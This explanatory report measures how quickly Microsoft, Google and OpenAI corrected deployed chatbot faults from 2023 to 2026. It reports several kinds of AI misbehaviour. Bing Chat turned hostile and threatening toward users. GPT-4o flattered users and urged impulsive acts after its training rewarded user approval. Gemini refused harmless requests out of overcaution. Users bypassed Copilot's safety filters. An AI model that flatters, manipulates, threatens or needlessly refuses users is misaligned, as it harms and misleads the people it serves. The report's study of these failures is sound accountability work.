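# How long developers take to correct language model behavior after deployment, 2023 to 2026

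## Which dates define the time from deployment to correction?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a product built on a language model, a program trained to continue text. The company runs the chatbot on its own servers and can change it at any time without users installing anything. Some of these changes go wrong. Since 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat has turned hostile toward users, Google's Gemini has drawn inaccurate pictures of historical people, and OpenAI's GPT-4o has flattered people to excess. xAI's Grok has written extremist posts and edited photographs into sexualized images, Anthropic's Claude has given weaker answers than users were used to, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models have kept producing metaphors about goblins.

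A behavior incident is a period in which a deployed language model product behaves in a way its developer later treats as a fault, or comes under public pressure to treat as one. Reported durations range from hours to months, partly because the faults differ and partly because people use different start and end events when they measure "time to correction."

### What a developer can change

A hosted chatbot has four layers that its developer can alter, and they differ in how fast a change can take effect.

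A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, change only through further training or when the developer swaps in another version. Training is slow. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o's flattery, describes how staff prepare an update. They test many small adjustments to the training separately, combine them into one model, evaluate it, and then try it on a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year. Returning to an earlier version, called a rollback, is much faster. Rolling back GPT-4o for all users took around 24 hours, which OpenAI says it needed to keep the service stable.

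The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It is plain text, so in principle new wording can take effect within minutes. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the model's flattery, and began the rollback the next day. Prompt edits can also cause harm just as quickly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a May 2025 change to Grok's system prompt, after which the chatbot brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

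Serving code is the software around the model that assembles the prompt, keeps the conversation history and passes requests to tools. Ezell and colleagues call much of it scaffolding. Fixing it takes an ordinary software release, which takes hours once developers know what to fix, but finding the problem can take much longer. Anthropic's post-mortem on its coding assistant, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

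The last layer is product settings and features, meaning default values, usage limits, and switches that turn a function on or off. These should be the quickest to change. Yet on March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, and did not restore it until April 7, 34 days later. Changing the setting back was easy, but the company first had to conclude that its choice had been wrong. The layer being changed determines the minimum time a correction takes, and the actual time can be many times longer.

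This timeline depends on the developer running the only copy in service. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that programmers had copied deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority took responsibility for them, and that nobody can recall software that anonymous users already have. Even a hosted model can be faulty in one product and sound in another. Anthropic reports that the 2026 faults did not affect its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude directly. An incident therefore concerns the developer's own product, with its particular prompt, code and settings.

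### Six dates and four intervals

Six dates mark out a complete incident. The right-hand column places them in an invented case.

| Date | What happens | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A model, prompt, setting or feature starts serving users | Day −20 |
| Onset | The faulty behavior begins | Day 0 |
| First public report | Someone publishes the earliest dated description that anyone can still find | Day 5 |
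| Acknowledgment | The developer first states in public that the behavior exists and is a problem | Day 9 |
| Containment | The developer stops or limits the behavior without removing its cause | Day 10 |
| Durable correction | The developer removes the cause and restores the affected function | Day 70 |

Suppose a company launches a chatbot on day −20. On day 0, a change to the serving code makes it lose track of what users told it earlier in long conversations. A user describes the problem on a forum on day 5, and the company confirms it on day 9. On day 10, the company caps conversations at ten messages, which hides the fault but prevents everyone from having long conversations. On day 70, it ships repaired code and lifts the cap.

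The 70 days from onset to durable correction divide into four intervals. Onset to report took 5 days, report to acknowledgment 4, acknowledgment to containment 1, and containment to durable correction 60. The first interval depends on how visible the fault is and how many people run into it. The second depends on whether the company is listening and willing to speak. Containment needs a crude measure that somebody can apply at once, and durable correction needs an understanding of the cause.

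The company took between 1 and 70 days to correct its chatbot, depending on the dates used. Containment came 1 day after acknowledgment, 5 days after the forum post and 10 days after onset, and durable correction came 70 days after onset. The company could accurately say "we fixed this within a day of confirming it" only if a cap counts as a fix. The choice of end date accounts for most of the difference. Moving the start from the forum post back to onset doubles the time to containment, whereas moving the end from containment to durable correction multiplies the time since onset by seven.

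In real incidents, these events may not occur in this order. A developer can contain a fault before acknowledging it, which makes the interval from acknowledgment to containment negative. Deployment and onset coincide when the fault is present at launch, but they can also be far apart. Grok, for example, had been in service long before the prompt change of May 2025.

Rollbacks are hard to assign to either of the last two dates. Withdrawing a bad update removes the cause from service but doesn't change the training process that produced it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the flattery, listed work still to do after the rollback, including refinements to its training techniques and system prompts. For dating purposes, a rollback counts as durable correction if it removes the faulty version and leaves users with a product that does what it did before. Later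 changes to training count as prevention. A rollback or shutdown that leaves users without a function they had counts as containment, however quickly it comes.

### Dating a real case

The time to correction starts when the behavior begins, if someone can date it. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a page of the software company's handbook, applies the same principle to outages by measuring time to recovery from when customers first feel the impact to when engineers mitigate it. If staff did not record the start of the impact, GitLab uses the time they declared the incident, and if they did not record a fix, it uses the time they marked the incident resolved. The first substitution shortens the measured time because it starts late, and the second lengthens it because it ends late.

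If nobody knows when a chatbot's fault began, the time to correction is counted from launch instead, which gives an upper limit because the fault cannot predate the product. Counting from the first public report gives a lower limit. In the invented case, if nobody had worked out what happened on day 0, outsiders would know only that the fault began between the launch on day −20 and the forum post on day 5. Containment would then have taken between 5 and 30 days, and durable correction between 65 and 90.

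*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which matches AI incidents to companies' securities filings, does not treat a system's release date as the start of harm unless the system has only a harmful use, as with an app for making fake nude pictures. Where a source shows only that the harm was already under way, the study records the date as "no later than". The release date is still useful as the earliest possible start of the harm, as long as it isn't treated as the actual start.

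Precise times matter most for the fastest corrections. If a company acknowledges a fault on day 9 and contains it on day 10, the gap could be anywhere from two minutes to almost 48 hours. When two calendar dates are *n* days apart, the elapsed time is more than *n* − 1 and less than *n* + 1 days. This uncertainty hardly affects a 70-day interval but makes a one-day interval nearly meaningless, so where sources give only the day, the interval is better given as a range. Staged releases widen that range. OpenAI's post-mortem dates the GPT-4o update to April 25, 2025, but also explains that the rollout began on April 24 and finished on the 25th. The company also gives no time zone for its "late Sunday night" prompt edit, and late Sunday night in San Francisco is already Monday morning in London. The dates of Microsoft's restrictions on Bing Chat and Google's on Gemini are ambiguous in the same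 ways.

Every date also needs a named source, because outsiders can check some dates but have to rely on the developer for others. They can check a forum post, a press statement or an archived web page. They can usually check a fix that arrives in a numbered release, such as version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, to which Anthropic attributes the repair of the reasoning bug on April 10. They cannot check that the bug went out on March 26, or when GPT-4o's rollback reached the last user, because only the developer has those records and it decides which to publish. The developer's dates are probably the most accurate, but nobody else can correct them. For the same reason, the six dates do not include the moment when staff first noticed a fault internally, although it would be the fairest starting point for judging their speed.

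Some developers record dates as events unfold, which is better evidence than a reconstruction weeks later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's public status page about an earlier period of weak answers, gives a time for each update. Anthropic wrote at 18:40 UTC on September 12 that it had found the root causes and deployed mitigations for each, and it marked the incident resolved at 20:38 on September 17. These are the times of the announcements, and users may have been getting normal answers for some time before either one.

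Some software engineers would object to measuring these intervals at all. Verica, which collects public reports of software failures in its Open Incident Database, holds that an incident's duration conveys little about it, partly because people find it hard to say when an incident starts or stops. It also wants companies to retire "mean time to resolve" because averages of durations mislead. That warning applies fully to a handful of dissimilar chatbot faults, where one that lasts for months outweighs all the quick ones in the average. GitLab reports a median instead. The difficulty of dating starts and stops is a reason to print both dates beside every interval, so that a reader who rejects one can recalculate the interval.

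### Why incident databases rarely hold these dates

Incident databases are public catalogs of AI harms. Most compile their entries from news reports, and they tend to keep a single date for each entry. Editors of the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, enter the date of the event if they can support it. Otherwise they use the date harm first occurred, then the date of a legal filing or first report, and finally the date of publication. The same column can therefore hold the date a harm began in one entry and the date a newspaper published its report in the next.

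The gap between those two kinds of date can be very large. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases and found a start of harm for only 4,276. For incidents with both dates, the database date was a median of 117 days after the start of harm, and the middle half of the delays ran from 5 to 485 days. These incidents include crashes, fraud and faulty facial recognition as well as chatbots, so the figure does not apply directly to language models. Abraham and colleagues found that the delay depends heavily on the kind of incident. Reports of self-driving car incidents came 170 days after the event on average, while the median delay for deepfakes after 2021 was one day. Part of that difference arises because the car figure is a mean, which a few very late reports pull upward. The curve they fitted to the car delays has a median of only about 17 days. They also discarded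 records, typically 8 to 13 percent, in which the report was dated before the incident or more than five years after it.

Some incidents have no clear start or end date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls these cases temporal ambiguities. Its main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's faulty parts entered the decision process, and just as unclear when the harm ended, because some of the children went into foster care. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, allows for such cases in its definition of an AI incident, which covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", since a circumstance need not have a specific date.

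Entries in an incident database can also cover very different numbers of events. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of the twelve matching entries, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were composite narratives, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users as a whole. The composite narratives account for nearly all of the estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 events, and entries like these have no single date of onset.

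Chatbot faults raise a similar problem because the product keeps changing during the incident. The 2026 Claude Code episode had three faults, which Anthropic dates from March 4 to April 7, from March 26 to April 10, and from April 16 to April 20. Users experienced them as one broad and inconsistent decline, and the company says it had trouble at first telling the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. The faults lasted 34, 15 and 4 days individually, but a database would probably record one 47-day episode, which includes six days between the second and third faults when none was active.

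Incident databases are least useful for dating the end of an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues record a start date for each incident but no end date, and they put later lawsuits and investigations in the same entry. Containment and correction dates must come from other sources, usually the developer, and exist only for faults that someone noticed. Paeth and colleagues doubt that compulsory reporting would fill every gap, since companies may not have kept adequate logs and some facts are permanently lost. The date of the first public report is also uncertain, because it is the date of the oldest surviving complaint found so far and moves earlier whenever someone finds an older one.

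## How quickly did Microsoft and Google restrict Bing Chat and Gemini?

Microsoft restricted Bing Chat 10 days after opening a preview of it, and 86 days after the earliest known complaint about its hostility. The limited preview of the chatbot, part of a redesigned Bing search engine, opened on February 7, 2023. On February 17, Microsoft capped the length of conversations because long ones had turned hostile. Three days later, Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the information-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to a complaint on Microsoft's own support forum dated November 23, 2022, more than two months before the earliest complaint known until then.

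### Ten days in February 2023

Problems appeared within days of the launch of Bing Chat's preview. In the first week, the chatbot repeatedly made basic mistakes and denied being wrong in a long exchange with a reporter at GeekWire, a technology news site. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a conversation from February 12 in which Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and that a film already in theaters for two months had not been released yet.

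Microsoft acknowledged the problem on the night of Wednesday, February 15, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. The company reported that 71 percent of testers had given the answers a thumbs-up. It also said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone." It played the problem down, adding that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would not run into it.

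Microsoft named two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes matched the user's tone. Both fit how chatbots work, because a language model produces each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far. An angry exchange remains part of that text, and one hostile reply tends to make the next more likely. Clearing the conversation removes the text, and Microsoft was already considering a tool that would let users start from scratch.

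The best-known account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), appeared in the New York Times the next morning. Roose wrote that the chatbot had declared its love for him. Early on Friday, February 17, Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that Microsoft was still considering limits. Later that day, Microsoft capped the chat at 50 turns per day and 5 per session, counting one question and one reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the product cleared the earlier text.

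The column probably hastened the cap, but it cannot have started the process, because Microsoft had described the problem and suggested the reset tool the night before.

The 5-turn cap was a containment measure because it shortened the text that the model had to continue without changing the model itself. Microsoft defended the cap by reporting that the vast majority of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1 percent figure understates how many people the cap affected. If each question and each reply counts as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, and the cap also cut off conversations that would have run from 6 to 24 turns. Microsoft's announcement gave no figure for those conversations.

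Microsoft had responded more drastically in 2016, when it took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline after less than 24 hours of racist output (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). In 2023 it kept Bing Chat running and restricted the kind of use that had led to its failures.

### The complaints from India

The older complaint came from Deepa Gupta, a user in India who was trying out a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) retells the exchange. By Gupta's account, the chatbot became rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia and, when threatened with being reported, replied that nobody would listen. A Microsoft support representative asked on the forum whether the post was about Bing at all, according to Matsakis, and another user wrote that the bot should be removed or "fixed completely."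 Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, found another similar complaint from December 5.

The dates are better established than the quotations. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* checked the thread's history and found that nobody had edited the question or the replies since posting them. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those journalists received in February, including the sentence patterns and the smiling emoji.

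A Microsoft spokesperson described Sydney as an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models," which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020, and said that lessons from the tests had informed the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." In an exchange that a reader copied into Marcus's newsletter, Parakhin said the markets were mostly India and Indonesia and that the team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues. He later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases.

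This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive responses going back to November. The 86 days could reflect a failed repair, if engineers worked on the chatbot's tone all winter, or a complaint that never reached them, if nobody connected the forum thread with the product. Parakhin's concession and the puzzled support reply favor the second explanation. Microsoft told Bloomberg only that it continued to tune its techniques, which would be true of any product under development.

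Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such failures would be impossible to discover in the lab, and the company later wrote that its internal testing would not typically produce sessions that long. But ordinary users had already used the chatbot in the trial in India, and one of them described the failure on Microsoft's own site 76 days before the preview opened.

Gupta may have used the same model that powered the new Bing. If Microsoft tested only older models in India, the complaint was a warning about a predecessor, and the fault in the new product began on February 7. Microsoft (2023) confirmed in a document on responsible AI that the new Bing used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Windows Central relays a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft released a test of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI had launched it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market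 without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarizes a New Yorker investigation that dated the test to 2022 and found that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests and later confirmed it.

These reports make it more likely that the November complaint and the February headlines concern the same fault, though Gupta's conversation could still have run on an older model. The 86-day figure is the better measure of how long Microsoft left a publicly described behavior in place across versions of its chatbot, because the 10-day figure covers only the version that made the news.

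Microsoft may also have had a private warning. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI advised Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Neither company has to publish such warnings, so they seldom provide a usable date.

Even the public complaint could easily have disappeared. In July 2025, Willison added a note to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) that the forum was gone and an archived copy of the thread remained. If Schmidt had not spotted the thread in 2023, the earliest known report would probably date from February 2023, and the longest defensible interval would be about 10 days.

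### Raising the cap

Many testers asked for longer conversations as soon as the cap took effect. Microsoft raised the cap the following week, calling the hostile sessions "a handful of cases," and executives announced further increases on Twitter. The limit reached 20 turns per session by the end of March and 30 by June.

| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day | Days since the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
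| February 17 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| February 21 or 22 | 6 | 60 | 4 or 5 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | 7 |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | 15 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | 19 |
| By March 14 | 15 | 150 | 25 |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 | 42 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | 104 |

Microsoft raised the daily limit faster than the session limit, which bore directly on the fault. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports that Parakhin doubled the original daily allowance within a week and that ordinary searches stopped counting toward it. The session limit had risen by one turn by then, and it reached 8 on March 4, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023).

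By March 14, Microsoft had raised Bing Chat's session limit back to 15 questions, the length at which it had reported trouble a month earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023). Its executives gave assurances about the product that outsiders could not check. Digital Trends (2023) quotes a March 8 post in which Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, attributed the expansion to "steady progress with quality of experience". Before raising the limit to 20 turns, Microsoft tested it over a weekend, and Michael Schechter, a vice president, said that everything seemed to work well, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

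### Gemini's pictures of people

A year later, Google had trouble with the image generation feature it had added to Gemini, the chatbot formerly known as Bard, in early February 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, a post on February 23, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote that the feature had launched "three weeks ago," which means about February 1 or 2.

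Users complained about the race of the people in Gemini's images. When asked for a German couple of the 1820s, Gemini produced a Native American man and an Indian woman, and when asked for German soldiers of 1929, it produced indigenous soldiers. The earliest dated complaint in the coverage is a sarcastic February 20 X post about the couple, reproduced in a news report in the AI Incident Database. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, writes that the criticism began on Wednesday, February 21, when users posted pictures of the American Founding Fathers as people of color and Elon Musk joined in.

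Earlier complaints may well exist. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* describes a controversy that "heated up" that week, which is consistent with quieter complaints before then. By February 20, users had had the feature for about 19 days. Raghavan traced the historical errors to choices Google made while building the feature, so the fault was probably there from the start. If so, either people noticed it and their posts attracted no attention, or few users asked for pictures of historical figures until others shared their results.

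Google reacted quickly once the pictures spread. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, acknowledged the errors on February 21. He defended the aim of showing a range of people for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, and promised further tuning for historical subjects. On the morning of February 22, Google announced that it would pause images of people and release an improved version "soon." The pause at first affected other images too. When Popular Science tried the service that morning, it could not get an image of any kind, only a notice that Google was working on pictures of people.

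One day after the pause, Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the feature to show people of many backgrounds, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players may want to see a variety. The tuning did not allow for requests where variety is wrong, such as those that name an ethnicity or a particular historical setting, which accounts for the German couple. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive, which accounts for users' complaints that they could not get a picture of a white person at all.

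The two errors may therefore have started at different times, the first at launch and the second at some unknown point in the following three weeks. Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant further training of the image model, Imagen 2, or instructions that Google attached to users' requests and could have rewritten quickly. He promised significant improvement and "extensive testing" before Google turned the function back on, and warned that Gemini would still make mistakes.

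Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported Google's announcement on August 28, 2024, that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a newer image model, Imagen 3. The announcement came 188 days after the pause. Paying subscribers got the feature first, so everyone else waited longer. Google may have held the feature back until the new model was ready, so 188 days is an upper limit on how long the repair took.

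### Fast restriction, slow return

Microsoft took less time than Google to restrict its product after the public launch, but far longer after the earliest known complaint.

| Interval | Bing Chat | Gemini's images of people |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch to restriction | 10 days (February 7 to 17, 2023) | About 21 days (about February 1 to February 22, 2024) |
| Earliest known complaint to restriction | 86 days (November 23, 2022, to February 17, 2023) | 2 days (February 20 to 22, 2024) |
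| Acknowledgment to restriction | 2 days (February 15 to 17, 2023) | 1 day (February 21 to 22, 2024) |
| Restriction to return of the function | Partial after 42 days (by March 31, 2023) and 104 days (June 1, 2023) | 188 days, for paying users (February 22 to August 28, 2024) |

Microsoft and Google were most alike in how quickly they moved from acknowledging the fault to restricting the product. Each did so within two days, and within days of wide publicity. Shortening conversations or switching off a category of picture takes only a change of settings. Both restrictions removed far more than the faulty behavior. Microsoft also cut off long conversations that were civil, and Google withdrew accurate pictures of people along with the inaccurate ones.

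Public attention seems to have prompted the restrictions more than the faults themselves did. Bing's preview brought in many new users and journalists at once, so the effects of user complaints and press coverage are hard to separate. Gemini is the clearer case, because its image feature had been in use for almost three weeks and the obvious change around February 20 was that the pictures began to spread.

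The cases differ most in how they ended. On a known date, Google restored the feature it had suspended, although this alone does not prove that the new version handled historical subjects correctly. Microsoft loosened its restriction gradually, so it is much harder to tell when, or whether, the company fixed Bing Chat.

There is some evidence that Microsoft fixed Bing Chat's behavior. From mid-March 2023, users could again have conversations as long as those in which the problems had appeared, and the chatbot's hostility made far fewer headlines than in February. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, written after the initial uproar, described the chatbot as "in a much better place" than at its release.

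Other facts suggest that Microsoft had only restricted the chatbot. Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, notes that Microsoft had placed no limits on the chat at its debut, when some testers held two-hour sessions. Long conversations had not fully returned by June, so the correction was not yet durable. Microsoft also restricted subjects. By February 24, Mollman reported, Bing was answering questions about its feelings or about Sydney with a stock refusal to continue the conversation. Such a refusal hides the behavior but does not change the model's tendency to produce it.

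That tendency persisted a year later. In February 2024 users publicized prompts that made the same product, by then renamed Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that these users had deliberately tried to bypass its safety filters, and that people using the service as intended would not see such answers.

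## Why was GPT-4o's flattery missed before release and withdrawn within days?

OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o five days after the release began. Unlike Microsoft and Google, it did so without removing a function, because it could restore the previous version. In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The restored version was also sycophantic, though less so, and the problem took months to reduce.

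### Five days in April 2025

On Friday, April 25, the second day of the rollout, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality." The same day, a user on X complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately." Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), first published on April 26, also quotes Altman conceding that the model "glazes too much," slang for overpraising.

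The word "lately" is odd for a change that was at most a day old, and the user may have meant the version before it. Other users had certainly complained about that version. On April 21, three days before the rollout, Ars Technica reported that users were tired of ChatGPT's tone, in an article that survives as Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025). Public reports of flattery in GPT-4o therefore began before the update that OpenAI withdrew for it.

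Over the weekend, users prompted the chatbot to give them absurd compliments. One asked for an IQ estimate in deliberately misspelled English and got an answer of 130 to 145. OpenAI spent those two days monitoring usage and feedback. On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying." Staff changed the system prompt late that night and began the full rollback on Monday. Free users had the earlier version by Tuesday, April 29, and Altman expected paying users to have it later that day. OpenAI published its first explanation that Tuesday, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), and a longer post-mortem on Friday, May 2.

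OpenAI began the rollout on April 24, contained the flattery after 3 days (April 27) and completed the rollback after 5 (April 29). Counting from Altman's reply on April 25, containment took 2 days and the rollback 4. Microsoft had contained Bing Chat's hostility about as quickly, but its cap on chat turns stayed in some form for months.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI uses several sources of scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and gives each signal a weight.

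The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless when engineers test them separately can together make a model flatter users. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer totals 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. If *w* starts at zero, either of two changes that add 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead, but both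 together raise *w* to 0.4, and training then favors flattery. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and it called its account an early assessment.

The company then had four chances to catch the fault:

- Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- Its safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. A model that praises an ordinary user's bad idea would pass.
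- In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behavior with that of people who still have the old one. The users who tried the update liked it.
- Experienced staff also chatted with the model before launch, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the update because it chose its measurements over its testers' impressions. Employees described the choice in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Engineers had built many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

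The A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the test checked whether users liked the model's answers, and training had already rewarded the model for answers that users liked. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The testers' impressions were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on a list of known problems, and OpenAI gave them the least weight.

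The two accounts differ on how much the testers understood. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if staff had already identified sycophancy, a better test might not have changed the release decision, because the company was willing to overrule people whose judgment conflicted with its usage figures.

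Sycophancy was a known problem before the release. According to the Ars Technica article, members of the same team told The Verge on February 12, 2025, 71 days before the rollout, that eliminating it was a priority. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related behavior, such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that research part of its release process. After the rollback, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch.

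### Why the repair was quick

OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the earlier version and did not need to train a new one. Staff also knew when the fault had begun, because they had released the update days before. The flattery was obvious in single replies, so anyone could see it by asking ChatGPT a silly question, and staff could test a new system prompt the same way.

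A rollback also works before anyone understands the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI decided on Sunday, April 27, to go back to the old version, and teams met on Monday to work out what had gone wrong. That Monday, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that GPT-4o had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects," and that the team had found an antidote, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025). This first diagnosis was at best incomplete, since OpenAI attributed the problem to training in its post-mortem four days later. If the company had had to find the cause first, as it did with the goblin metaphors in its GPT-5 models, the flattery would have lasted longer.

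The rollback was easier because hardly anyone defended the new version in public. The A/B test had suggested that people would use it more, so OpenAI was giving up some expected use, but its most vocal users were demanding the rollback. When the company tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether that August, its most vocal users objected.

### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, reports that the restored model was still sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered GG as well as HH, the version it replaced. They report that OpenAI chose GG because it was better at math, science and coding than its predecessors, and the company did not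 want to lose those gains.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that, besides withdrawing the update, the company adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in service, though prompts affect a model's output less than further training does. Mikhail Parakhin, formerly of Microsoft, had made a similar point during the rollback. The Decoder reported him as saying that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in its weights and a company cannot switch it off. About two weeks after the update, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that anything had been fixed.

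The thumbs signal cannot explain flattery in a version that came before it. People involved in the training told the Journal that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o. This training is a likelier cause. If users tend to prefer the more flattering of two answers, it would have pushed GPT-4o toward flattery for months, and the April update would have pushed it further.

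The rollback was a lasting fix for the April update, but not for ChatGPT's tendency to flatter, which was already present in early April.

### Measuring the tendency

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. The company scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

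These figures confirm that GPT-4o was still quite sycophantic more than three months after the rollback. They do not show how much the rollback reduced sycophancy, because the document gives no score for the withdrawn April version. They may also understate GPT-5's sycophancy, since OpenAI used its own sycophancy score to train the model. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, warned against using their sycophancy test in training because a model would learn to satisfy the judge, and its score would stop tracking its real behavior.

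Outside researchers found a similar improvement. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues ran simulated 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and rated the intensity of overt praise on a scale up to 3. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 0.78. Through the API, the scores were 1.98 and 0.77.

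Klem and Peters tested newer models from four companies, including ChatGPT-5.3. They submitted posts from a Reddit forum in which people had asked whether they behaved badly and the forum had blamed them. They then checked whether the model validated the poster or softened its criticism. The consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the same companies' APIs, though the gap varied by model and sometimes reversed. Almost all published tests of sycophancy use APIs, so they may understate the sycophancy ordinary users see.

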